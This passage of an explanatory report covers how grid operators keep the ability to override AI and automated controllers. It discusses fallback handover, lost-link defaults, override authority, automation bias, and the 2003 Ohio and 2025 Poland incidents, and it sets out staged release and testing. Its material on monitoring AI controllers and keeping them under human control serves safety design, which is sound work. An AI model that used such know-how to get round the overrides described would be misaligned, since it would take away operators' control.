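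Suppose the controller has a device absorbing 40 Mvar of reactive power, and the voltage is 1 kilovolt above target. The fallback regulator has a K of 5 Mvar per kilovolt and, because it has been idle, a stored correction of zero. It would therefore start by setting the device to absorb only 5 Mvar. If each Mvar changes the voltage by 0.04 kilovolts, the voltage would jump by 1.4 kilovolts just as a person took over. Starting with a stored correction of 35 Mvar avoids the jump, because the regulator then begins at 40 Mvar.

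While idle, the fallback therefore has to track the device's actual output. A smooth start is right only when the current output is tolerable. If the controller has pushed a device to a dangerous setting, the fallback should move the device away from that setting as fast as the equipment safely allows.

### Showing what was half done

An override can interrupt a plan partway through. In the earlier example, the controller had to shift 130 megawatts of generation before it could open the overloaded line C. If someone stops it after 65 megawatts, 1,065 megawatts still flow to the city, and C carries about 311 against its limit of 300. Opening C would still break the N-1 rule, because A or B alone can carry only 1,000. The operator therefore has to finish the shift or find another remedy, and needs to know how far the plan had got.

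The display should list each unfinished command and show whether the controller has sent it, the device has acknowledged it, or a separate measurement has confirmed the result. A breaker can acknowledge an order to open and then jam, so only zero current through it confirms that it opened. The list should run on a system that keeps working when the controller fails.

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. The operator could then see which recent commands came from a colleague and which from the controller.

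### When the link is lost

A device can detect a lost link if it expects a short message at regular intervals. Suppose a message is due every ten seconds and 1 per cent of messages go missing at random. A device that reacts to two missing messages in a row would raise a false alarm almost every day. Waiting for three would reduce this to about one false alarm every four months, but the device would take about 30 seconds to detect a real failure. The message should also carry the result of a fresh calculation, because a controller can stop calculating while another part of its software keeps sending messages.

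Each device then needs its own response, since the safe state of one can endanger another. The following are examples:

| Equipment | Response to a lost link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaker | Stays as it is | Opening it could overload other lines |
| Reactor | Follows a local voltage rule | Voltage can rise within seconds |
| Battery | Holds its output for five minutes, then moves gradually to local frequency control | The link may return |
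| Electrolyser | Holds a safe setting for five minutes, then shuts down and isolates its tanks | Nobody can supervise it remotely |
| Fan in the hydrogen room | Keeps running | Stopping it could let gas build up |

The control room needs the same list, so that an operator who has lost contact with a battery for eight minutes knows it should be on local frequency control and can plan accordingly.

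### From alarm to stable manual control

The battery example shows how these parts work together. The line can carry up to 330 megawatts for 15 minutes, counted from when the flow passes 300 megawatts. The controller is cutting the battery's output by 10 megawatts a minute.

| Time | Event | Battery | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flow passes the line's rating | 50 MW | 300 MW |
| 0:30 | A separate meter at the other end of the line triggers an alarm | 45 MW | 305 MW |
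| 2:00 | The operator has compared the two meters and takes manual control; the switch confirms | 30 MW | 320 MW |
| 3:00 | The operator has checked the unfinished commands and orders the battery back to 60 MW | 30 MW | 320 MW |
| 5:00 | The flow is back within the rating | 50 MW | 300 MW |
| 6:00 | The battery reaches its target | 60 MW | 290 MW |
| 11:00 | Flow and voltage have stayed steady for five minutes | 60 MW | 290 MW |

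The operator spends the minute after the takeover checking whether a reactor has disconnected, because the controller had sent the command but received no confirmation. The operator finds no current in the reactor, which means it is already disconnected, and leaves it that way.

Although the line was above its rating for only five of the 15 minutes it could withstand, the operator took over with just one minute to spare, because the flow would have passed 330 megawatts at 3:00. An alarm set to sound when the two meters disagreed by more than, say, 20 megawatts would have gone off before the controller started its cut.

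Manual control is stable only while the resources it relies on last. A battery with 90 megawatt-hours left can supply 60 megawatts for an hour and a half, so the operator has to arrange other generation within that time.

### Giving control back

The end of the alarm is not a good enough reason to restart the controller, because a frozen meter can start working again and freeze the next day. Before releasing the stop, staff should check that:

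1. someone has found the cause and fixed it;
2. the controller's readings agree with independent ones;
3. the network has stayed within its limits for a set time, such as 30 minutes;
4. the controller has calculated commands during that time without sending them, and a person has found them sensible;
5. all temporary limits are back to normal or have a new expiry time.

The controller can then take back control of one device at a time. In the example, the operator might let it set the battery anywhere between 50 and 70 megawatts for the first hour. Even if the controller makes a mistake within that range, the line will not exceed its rating as long as demand stays the same.

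### Google's cooling system and its successor

Google's data centres are an early public example of such a handover. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed software that recommended cooling settings, which staff applied by hand. Staff said this took too much effort and supervision, and by 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which cloud software chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to conventional rules. If the AI system broke a safety limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes.

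Leaving AI control was probably easier at those plants than it would be on an electricity network, because the plants had already run on rules and the main drawback of returning to them was higher energy use. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators used the override or how long a transfer took.

The reported average saving from Google's autonomous data centre cooling system was about 30 per cent. The earlier recommendations had saved about 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google had kept the autonomous system within a narrower range for safety, which may explain part of the difference. But Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always directly comparable.

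Google and DeepMind then tested a similar system with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, on a university campus and in a commercial building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. The researchers had the building systems modified to switch safely between the ordinary rules and the AI. They alternated between the two daily in tests that lasted three months, so control switched dozens of times.

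One study excluded the first two hours after each handover from its results, so that the effects of one controller would not be attributed to the other. A person who takes over a plant also inherits the effects of earlier decisions, so the first few readings are a poor guide to whether the takeover is working.

The system that Luo and colleagues studied had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured quantities. They found that building managers easily recognised a breach when they saw one but struggled to list every limit in advance. This is a strong argument for an override because a person can act on a limit that nobody wrote down. Some of the written limits also conflicted, leaving the software with no permitted action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the existing controller takes over when no safe action remains. It notes that the evidence comes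 from two field experiments, not a broad and lasting deployment.

### Who may override

An operator who has to ask for permission may spend the whole time budget waiting for an answer. In the battery example, if a call to a manager had taken more than a minute, the override would have come too late.

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others. The company must also give its control-room operators the authority to approve planned outages of its monitoring and control equipment. An autonomous controller is control equipment, so the person on shift should be able to refuse an update to it during a storm.

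The standard places the main duty on the company, so the company should put the individual's authority in writing. Anyone on shift should be able to veto an action, freeze the controller, tighten a limit or take manual control without asking permission, and should face no penalty for doing so in good faith. Loosening a limit or restarting the controller is rarely as urgent, so these should require a second qualified person's agreement. The controller's supplier should not be able to release a stop.

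Two people can also give conflicting orders. On the network, only one desk at a time should control each device, and the screen should show which desk that is. At a fuel plant, an order to shut down should always take priority.

American nuclear regulation shows how to let people break a rule in an emergency without making the rule meaningless. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within those conditions is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. The plant can act quickly because the approver is normally on shift and the regulator reviews the decision only afterwards.

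### When the person is wrong

People also override automatic systems that are right. In March 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators cut back the flow because a misleading reading suggested that the reactor's cooling system was too full, and part of the core melted.

A designer should separate the limits a person may exceed for a while from the safety trips that nobody may bypass while the plant is running. The limits include a line's normal rating, the number of times a reactor may switch in an hour, and a battery's minimum charge. The trips include shutdowns for gas leaks, high pressure, and oxygen in a hydrogen tank. At Gangneung, staff kept the plant running after measuring dangerous oxygen levels, and an automatic trip that they could not bypass would have stopped it.

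When someone exceeds a limit in the first group, the system should record who did it, why, and when the permission ends. The response has to finish before then, as with any emergency rating.

Using more sensors addresses the usual objection to trips that nobody can bypass, which is that a faulty sensor will shut down a healthy plant. If a gas detector has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, one detector alone would cause a needless shutdown about every two years. If two of three detectors have to agree, false alarms would cause a shutdown only about once in 65 years, as long as the detectors fail independently and staff repair each fault within the week. But two detectors then have to be close enough to a real leak to sense it in time. If staff have to disable a trip for repairs, they should first shut the plant down and isolate the fuel.

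### Switching off rooftop solar

Because a control-room operator cannot take manual control of 100,000 rooftop solar systems one at a time, Australia has built a collective override called the emergency backstop. On mild, sunny days, rooftop solar can supply so much of the demand that too few large generators remain running to keep the network stable. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) defines the backstop as a way to reduce the total output of small generators when other options have run out.

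AEMO instructs the companies that run the local networks, and their servers send commands to the inverters. In Victoria, the rules have covered new, upgraded and replacement solar systems above 200 kilovolt-amperes since October 2023. Since October 2024 they have also covered smaller systems that are new or have a replacement inverter, according to the state energy department's *Requirements for Distributed Solar* (DEECA, 2025). Most homes need an internet connection to comply, and customers are responsible for reconnecting the inverter when they change their Wi-Fi password. The backstop does not affect a household's supply from the grid.

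South Australia first used its emergency backstop in March 2021, and used it again in November 2022 after storm damage cut its main link to the rest of the eastern network. Western Australia, Queensland and Victoria also have a backstop, according to the NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism*. Ausgrid's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* describes a gradual introduction in New South Wales during the second half of 2026.

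A backstop may be able to remove much less power than the installed solar capacity. Suppose a region's rooftops are producing 1,000 megawatts, and 40 per cent of that comes from systems new enough to fall under the rules. If 85 per cent of those systems are online and 90 per cent of the online ones respond to the command, the operator can remove only 306 megawatts. Even if all of them were online and responded, the operator could remove only 400 megawatts, because the rules don't cover older systems.

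Measuring compliance requires tests as well as a count of approved equipment. Victoria's distribution companies must run two to four tests a year. They must also publish the number and total capacity of enabled systems and the length of unplanned server outages. The most useful test result would be the change in measured output a few minutes after the command, since an inverter can acknowledge a command without carrying it out.

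AEMO reports that unclear responsibilities have made high compliance harder to enforce. PV Tech's *AEMO calls for ‘emergency backstop’ on Australia’s NEM to manage rooftop solar* reported AEMO's earlier warning that backstop capacity in South Australia, Victoria and Queensland might be insufficient from 2025 if compliance stayed at its existing rate.

AEMO expects a working system to take three to five years of learning by doing. Until then, a network company that urgently needs more control can raise the local voltage until solar inverters disconnect. This works on old inverters as well as new ones and needs no internet connection, but the company cannot choose exactly which homes disconnect, and their neighbours' appliances also receive the higher voltage. Khashei, Rajabpour and colleagues (*Emergency PV backstop mechanism*, 2026) are developing models to calculate how far to adjust the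 transformers that raise the voltage.

### When a rooftop loses contact

The default setting for a lost connection matters more when thousands of devices share it. If 100,000 homes each export 5 kilowatts and drop to 1.5 kilowatts when they lose contact with the distribution company's server, a server failure at noon would cost the network 350 megawatts. A simultaneous drop would resemble the sudden loss of a power station, but if each inverter waits a random time of up to 30 minutes before reducing its output, the network loses only about 12 megawatts a minute.

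A command to switch off should also have an expiry time, because a home that loses its internet connection while switched off might never receive the release. In a control room, by contrast, a stop should last until a person releases it. Inverters should return at random times, since many returning at once could cause another emergency.

Manufacturers can have their own remote access to the inverters. DEECA's guidance lets an inverter comply through a manufacturer's cloud platform, as long as the platform stays connected to the distribution company's server. Remote access helps manufacturers fix faults, but a manufacturer with access to 300 megawatts of inverters has as much influence on the network as the control room of a large power station.

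Each inverter should follow the lowest export limit it receives from any source, so that a manufacturer cannot cancel an emergency cut. This rule would not stop the manufacturer from switching off all its inverters by mistake. The network company also needs a cap on how many inverters the manufacturer can update or command in an hour, enforced by something other than the manufacturer's server.

### Losing remote control in Poland

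On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control and communication equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. No AI controller was involved. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, the distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating.

That outcome suited a cold, snowy day when the country needed the power. On a sunny spring day with too much generation, the companies might have needed to reduce the farms' output and had no way to do it remotely. Five crews visiting six sites each, at an hour and a half per site, would have taken nine hours. A breaker on the network's side of each connection, with its own communication link, would let the control room disconnect a farm without using any of the farm's equipment.

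CERT Polska concluded that the Polish network would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped generating. A senior minister had said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The minister may have been thinking of another of the attackers' targets, a large heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked the attack there, and the heat stayed on.

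At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped the steam turbine and water treatment system at about 7 a.m. and locked staff out of the industrial controllers that ran them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that staff began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, which kept the outage short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

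Maintenance was under way that day, so plant staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. They could restart the equipment without knowing the real cause, but only with working backups and access to the controllers. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which is a good reason to keep copies elsewhere.

The attackers stayed in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after recovery began, and could have interfered with the recovery. A plant therefore needs a way to cut all outside connections and still run under local control. Staff should cut these connections before they reload anything, even if they suspect only a contractor's mistake.

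## Keeping control-room operators able to intervene

An override is useful only if the person on shift notices the trouble, works out what is wrong and still knows how to run the equipment by hand. Automation makes this less likely, because people who seldom have to act lose track of the network and get out of practice.

### The hardest moments and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained the problem with examples from process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having gone a long time without practice.

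The first skill to fade is judging how much to do and when. Suppose the voltage is 3 kilovolts too high, one reactor would lower it by that amount, and the display lags by ten seconds. A practised operator switches in one reactor and waits, but one who is out of practice sees no change, switches in a second, and ends up with the voltage 3 kilovolts too low. Bainbridge adds that the out-of-practice operator may be unable to tell whether the odd response comes from a fault or from their own mistake.

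Operators also need time to form an up-to-date mental picture of the network. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators had only 20 minutes for their entire response to the overload on line C, so anyone who had not been following the network would have had to act on a partial picture. Operators in Spain had less than a minute. For failures that fast, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, and says nobody should build the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

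Operators can't realistically watch closely all the time. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. Suppose a controller has 200 Mvar of reactive power in reserve and uses 10 Mvar more each minute to keep the voltage from rising above 410 kilovolts. The voltage display stays flat for 20 minutes, until the reserve runs out and the voltage starts to climb. An alarm set to sound when half the reserve is gone would give the operator ten minutes' warning.

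These problems may not show up in the first years of a new system, when its operators used to do the job by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on skills the next generation of staff would never acquire.

### A silent alarm system in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No AI was involved. The alarm and logging software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 2:14 p.m., according to BTW Media's retelling of the official chronology. The first of the company's 345-kilovolt lines to touch a tree disconnected at 3:05 p.m.

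Until then the network was within its limits. The final official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes a simulation of conditions just before that first loss. Investigators tested more than 800 contingencies, and none would have overloaded a line or pushed a voltage outside its limits. After the line was lost, two of those contingencies would have pushed several other lines above their emergency ratings at once. Under the rules, operators had at most 30 minutes to make the network secure again.

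Because the alarm had failed, the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, and they "took no action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The cascade became uncontrollable about an hour after the first line was lost.

So the operators had far more time than in Spain, but a failed alarm system looks the same as one with nothing to report. Bainbridge had asked 20 years earlier who would notice when the alarms stopped working. A test alarm sent every minute, and checked like the messages that reveal a lost link, would have exposed the failure at about 2:17 p.m., some 48 minutes before the first line touched a tree.

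A working alarm might not have been enough. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of the people and organisations involved. The task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy as the first cause, including the company's failure to use an effective contingency analysis. Staff were aware of some problems, since the company's reliability operator was worried about low voltage at 1:13 p.m. and asked for more reactive power.

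But the company had given them little planning to rely on. Its summer study had assumed that every transmission line and transformer would be in service. Investigators found no plan for the sudden loss of the Perry nuclear plant, although the company's 1998 study had shown this to be the most critical single contingency for the Cleveland area. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the final report concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. To do this, an operator who had seen the alarms would still have had to decide, without a prepared plan, to black out part of a city.

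### Approval by habit

When software proposes actions for approval, the danger is that operators will accept them without enough scrutiny. This automation bias can develop even in conscientious people because the software is usually right. Suppose a program makes six proposals an hour and 99 in 100 are sound. The operator will see a wrong one about every 17 hours and, at four minutes a review, will spend nearly seven hours reviewing proposals for each mistake. An operator who approves everything unread will be right 99 per cent of the time and will look efficient.

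A manager therefore learns almost nothing from a high approval rate. Planting wrong proposals and counting how many the operator rejects is more informative. This test belongs in a simulator, because Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a live system's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it. If an operator rejects 12 of 20 planted errors, about four in every 1,000 real proposals would be both wrong and approved. That estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that operators are as alert on shift as they are in a test.

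People can also trust automation too little. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes misuse, in which people rely on a system where they should not, from disuse, in which they reject one that works. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch it to manual. She also quotes a 1972 finding that people let a computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Many designers would expect the opposite. Operators could therefore override an automatic controller during a storm, when manual control is hardest.

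### Studies with grid operators

Most of this evidence comes from factories and cockpits. Studies with electricity network staff are more relevant but much thinner.

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) is a perspective article based on scenarios from a workshop with companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic control. It describes grid engineers who still explore solutions by hand and check them in simulations, with few tools that suggest what to do. This work is slow, but it keeps their knowledge fresh, and an AI assistant would leave them less of it to do. Mussi and colleagues say that such systems must preserve human skills, and that people need meaningful tasks, autonomy and timely feedback to stay motivated.

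They also describe a simple quantity that a control-room screen could show, the "Last Time To Decide":

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

For line C, giving the instructions and waiting for the power stations to respond took 7.5 of the 20 minutes, so operators had to decide within 12.5 minutes of the start of the overload. An operator who sees only the 20-minute limit might think there is still time at minute 15.

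TenneT, which runs the high-voltage network in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has an AI-based advisory tool called GridOptions in its control room. It suggests ways to relieve overloads expected within the next 24 hours, and shows evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) examines how to let operators steer the calculations of such a tool. In two sessions in the control room, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. The account of the sessions doesn't give the number of participants.

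The sessions showed that decisions depend heavily on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast, both of which decrease as the moment to act approaches. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the forecasts disagree, so in the researchers' design the operator and the software explore several plans for different weather. Within the day, they prepare a series of actions to take in stages. In real time, the operator needs one plan quickly.

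In the real-time design, the operator first looks at the plans already prepared, then tells the software to study a particular region in under five minutes. The software returns options with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one. For line C, this could take half a minute for the alarm, one minute to set up the study, five to run it and two to choose, so the decision would come after 8.5 minutes, four minutes before the deadline. Having framed the problem themselves, the operator should also find it easier to take over if the software then failed.

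The design is sensible, but Koster and colleagues offer it as a first step, and no measurements yet support it. They say that showing evidence for and against each option reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the sessions did not test that claim.

Wenskovitch and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a neural network that recommends how to respond to a contingency. One pilot participant used it in a simulation of real-time grid operation while they measured trust, mental workload and usability. The purpose was to show developers how to get user feedback quickly, and one person can find problems such as a confusing screen. But if one operator in five would accept a dangerous recommendation, a trial with one person has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem. With 14 people, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

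None of these three studies can establish how often grid control-room operators approve wrong advice. A system operator that plans to rely on human approval needs to measure that rate with its own staff.

### When other companies' software makes bigger moves

Operators may also have to cope with software that someone else runs. RAND's popular summary attributes the decline in its simulated grid as AI spread to confusion among operators without AI. The working paper behind it, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), gives a different explanation.

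The "operators" in the paper are simulated companies, some generating power and others buying it for groups of customers. Each one tries to increase its own payoff, which falls sharply when total generation and consumption do not match. At each step the simulation picks one company at random, and unless it has lost its communications, it chooses an action with this probability:

probability of an action = e^(T × its payoff) / sum of e^(T × payoff) over all available actions

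A higher T makes the best action more likely to be chosen, but there is always some chance of a poor one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to between one and 12 companies on each side and ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps per run.

The study tested four advantages of AI separately: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best action. Only the wider choice of actions caused the decline, and no company in the model misread another's moves. Companies with AI could choose any possible action, while the others could make only small changes. Suppose a company with AI is producing 100 megawatts and, by a rare bad choice, jumps to 200. A company without AI that can change its output by 10 megawatts at a time needs ten turns to make up the difference, and another bad jump may come before then. Companies without AI steadied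 the system because each one's mistakes were small enough for the next to correct.

Restricting AI companies to small changes too eliminated the drift, but the system settled in a worse state than it did with few AI companies and a wide choice. On the paper's score, where the best result is about zero, it was more than 60 times as far from the best. That was still much better than the poor state it had drifted into before, which was almost five times further away.

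The paper was not formally peer reviewed, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. Their simulation has no overloaded lines or cascades. The paper gives both three and six as the number of AI companies per side at which performance was still stable, so it doesn't establish the number at which it becomes unstable. They recommend human oversight or keeping AI to non-critical roles, but their model had no overseer, so it provides no evidence about whether oversight works. The paper does support limiting the size of any single action, because a neighbouring control room can then correct a mistake with its existing equipment.

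### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator drills | Research on training process-plant operators, cited by Bainbridge | Nobody can simulate an unknown fault |
| Regular manual control | Skills fade without use, but the remedy itself is only a suggestion | Calm hours do not teach emergencies |
| Fewer, better-sorted alarms | Attention experiments show that people need alarms; sorting them is a recommendation | Sorting can hide a second fault |
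| Explanations | Studies link transparency to trust | More trust is harmful if the advice is wrong |
| Several options instead of one | In use at TenneT, with no measured effect on reliance | Takes time to compare them |
| Staffing for review time | The arithmetic of queues | Spare staff can lose practice too |

Drills have the best support, though the type of simulator matters. According to studies Bainbridge cites, simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach operators to recognise faults that show in steady readings. Faults that show as a change over time need a moving simulation, and training fast, accurate reactions needs a realistic one, which costs more. Learning to recognise known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones, so she suggests practising general strategies, with surprises that only the trainer knows about.

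Training drills for a grid controller could usefully include surprises such as a frozen meter, an alarm system that has stopped issuing alarms, and a plausible but dangerous proposal. The trainer should time each takeover and compare the slowest with the time available, because a slower-than-average operator may be on shift when a takeover is needed.

Bainbridge also suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. An operator who works 150 shifts a year and takes over for half an hour in each would get 75 hours of practice. This should happen when the network is calm, with the safety filter on. A manager who finds even this too risky has reason to doubt the override, since the same operators would have to take over in a storm with no notice.

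Explanations help most when an operator can check them quickly. "Line A would overload if line B failed" is more useful than "confidence 97 per cent" because the operator can look it up. Bainbridge argues that if a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when that is less efficient. This requirement would rule out some learned controllers for actions that need approval.

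An operator who receives an alarm every 3.6 seconds cannot read them, let alone decide what to do. If the loss of one substation sets off 300 alarms, the screen could show one message with the other 299 grouped under it. But one of those might come from a separate fault elsewhere in the same minute, so the software should group only the alarms that the loss would explain and display the rest. Bainbridge also reports a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to their own displays, so that operators could still see a few reliable values when the computer screens fail.

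### When a human check lowers safety

Adding more human checks to address these weaknesses can do harm. Bainbridge cites an example in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea of irony to the usual remedies, including training, procedures and design, which can worsen the problem they are supposed to reduce.

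Delay is the easiest drawback of human review to calculate. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 automatic actions are wrong. A reviewer stops six of them, but the wait makes 20 of the correct actions too late to work. There are now four wrong actions and 20 late ones, instead of 10 wrong ones. The check is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a late one. Opening the wrong line probably does. Failing to switch a reactor during a fast voltage rise could be as bad as switching the wrong one, in which case the check would make the network less safe.

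Adding a second reviewer can also increase the share of errors missed. Two people who each catch 60 per cent of errors independently would together miss only 16 per cent. If each relaxes because the other is checking, and catches only 30 per cent, they would miss 49 per cent, more than the 40 per cent that one careful person would miss.

This is a reason to remove checks that nobody can perform properly and spend the time on those that matter. It doesn't justify removing people from decisions that need their knowledge. RAND's simulation didn't include decisions of that kind, such as those that depend on knowing about a wildfire.

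### How many people to keep

A company should plan staffing around the work operators would face in the hour after the software stops. Suppose the software makes 40 adjustments an hour and a person can make 12. Manual control would need four people. If only two are on shift, they can make 24 adjustments, and simple regulators have to handle the other 16. If the company cannot arrange this, the software is doing more than its fallback can handle, and the company should either keep more people on call or give the software less to do.

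Software could also take on more of the work only when operators are busy. Bainbridge cites one cockpit simulation in which people performed a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot when the work was complex. This favours leaving some routine work to control-room operators on quiet days and giving more of it to the software in a storm. The screen then has to show at all times which tasks the software has taken, or the voltage may go unmonitored because operators wrongly assume the software is handling it.

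Simulator training takes operators away from the control desk, so it requires extra staff. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each person works 1,800 hours, five people can barely cover it. Giving each of them 100 hours in the simulator leaves 1,700, and the desk then needs a sixth person. A company that keeps only five will probably cancel training whenever somebody is ill.

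Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. A year without an override is therefore a poor reason to cut the budget for simulator training.

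## Testing the arrangement and judging whether it is good enough

A controller, its limits, its override and the people on shift can each pass their own tests and still fail together. For example, an override that works while the controller is idle may be too slow in a storm, when the controller is sending hundreds of commands over the same link. A designer therefore needs to test the whole arrangement under realistic conditions before the software controls any equipment.

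### A recovery plan that nobody had tested

Spain's recovery from the overvoltage blackout of April 2025 involved no AI, but it shows the difference between testing parts of a system and testing the whole. To restart a dead network, operators begin with power stations that can start without outside power, then reconnect other stations and customers gradually so that generation keeps matching demand.

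Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. Its report of 30 September 2026 judged the recovery "swift and effective", according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026). But the stations had only passed no-load start-up tests, and nobody had tested the rest of the process. These tests show that a station can start, but not that it can hold voltage and frequency steady while a town reconnects.

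Some stations in the contingency plans were also unavailable on the day, so operators had to use others. If a plan needs three particular stations and each is independently available 90 per cent of the time, all three are available only 73 per cent of the time. Maintenance at several stations at once is a separate danger because it can also make the substitutes unavailable. The CNMC wants Red Eléctrica to prevent scheduled outages from coinciding in this way and to hold joint tests that include the loss of communications and remote control.

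The inspection followed from a government decree. *Proyecto RD medidas refuerzo sistema eléctrico*, the regulator CNMC's comments on the draft, describes an update every three years for restoration and every three months for voltage control. NERC's restoration standard, EOP-005, also requires a test of each self-starting unit at least every three years, but lets companies check the rest of the plan by simulation. That is reasonable because a full test would mean blacking out a region, but three years is far too long for software that changes every month.

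### Four stages of release

A company can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by giving the software authority in stages. The criteria below are suggestions for a controller that runs a battery and two reactors.

| Stage | Enter when | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days in a simulator | Every limit has a number, and a year of data is ready | No unsafe command gets past the filter, even on the 20 hardest days | Any unsafe command gets through: fix the software and start again |
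| Running beside the control room without acting | This exact version has passed replay, and its commands cannot reach equipment | It has run for three months, including a major storm, and staff can explain every serious disagreement with operators | Live data differ from the replay data in a way nobody expected |
| Advice | Operators have trained with it, and reviews take less than half their time | In a simulator, operators catch at least 90% of planted errors and refuse under 10% of sound proposals | Either figure worsens, or operators fall behind |
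| Closed-loop control of a few reversible actions | Override drills finish in time, and the independent trip has passed its test | It has run for six months with no unexplained action; then add one permission | It acts inexplicably, breaks a limit, or an operator takes over too late |

Replay takes little effort, but a recording includes the effects of what operators did that day. Suppose the software would have switched in a reactor at 11:50, lowering the voltage by 3 kilovolts. The recorded readings after 11:50 no longer apply, because they come from a network without that change. A simulator has to recalculate the rest of the day, so staff should first check that it reproduces the recorded voltages when given the operators' real actions. They should also keep whole weeks out of the training data for testing, because consecutive days are so similar that Tuesday is a poor test of software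 trained on Monday.

The second stage, often called shadow running, tests the live data feeds, including late and missing readings. Operators shouldn't see the software's proposals at this stage, because they might follow them, and their agreement with the software would then prove little. When the operators and the software disagree, engineers should judge the two choices without knowing which one came from the software.

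The advice stage tests how well people review proposals. It provides almost no evidence about the override because the operators are still in control and have nothing to take over. The company therefore has to run override drills before closed-loop control begins.

Closed-loop control might start on weekdays only, with an extra person on shift, one reactor, and a battery allowed to move up to 10 megawatts either side of its schedule. The company should then add permissions one at a time. If the voltage began to swing after the company had allowed night operation, a second reactor and a wider battery range in the same week, engineers would struggle to find the cause.

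How far back the software goes should depend on what went wrong. A software fault sends it back to replay, while a bad data feed sends it back to shadow running. After a late takeover, it should only give advice until the company has fixed the override. Anyone on shift should be able to move the software back at once, but moving it forward should need a formal review.

The company also needs enough staff to do all this. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) attributes most failed AI investments to a poor match between business needs and an organisation's capabilities, not to the technology. That finding concerns financial returns, but a company with nobody to investigate disagreements would also learn little from shadow running.

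### Tests that try to make it fail

The conditions that make a controller fail rarely occur in normal operation, so testers have to create them. They can connect the real controller, selector switch and relays to a simulator that produces the electrical signals of a network. This method, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, reveals slow switches and wiring mistakes that a software-only test would miss.

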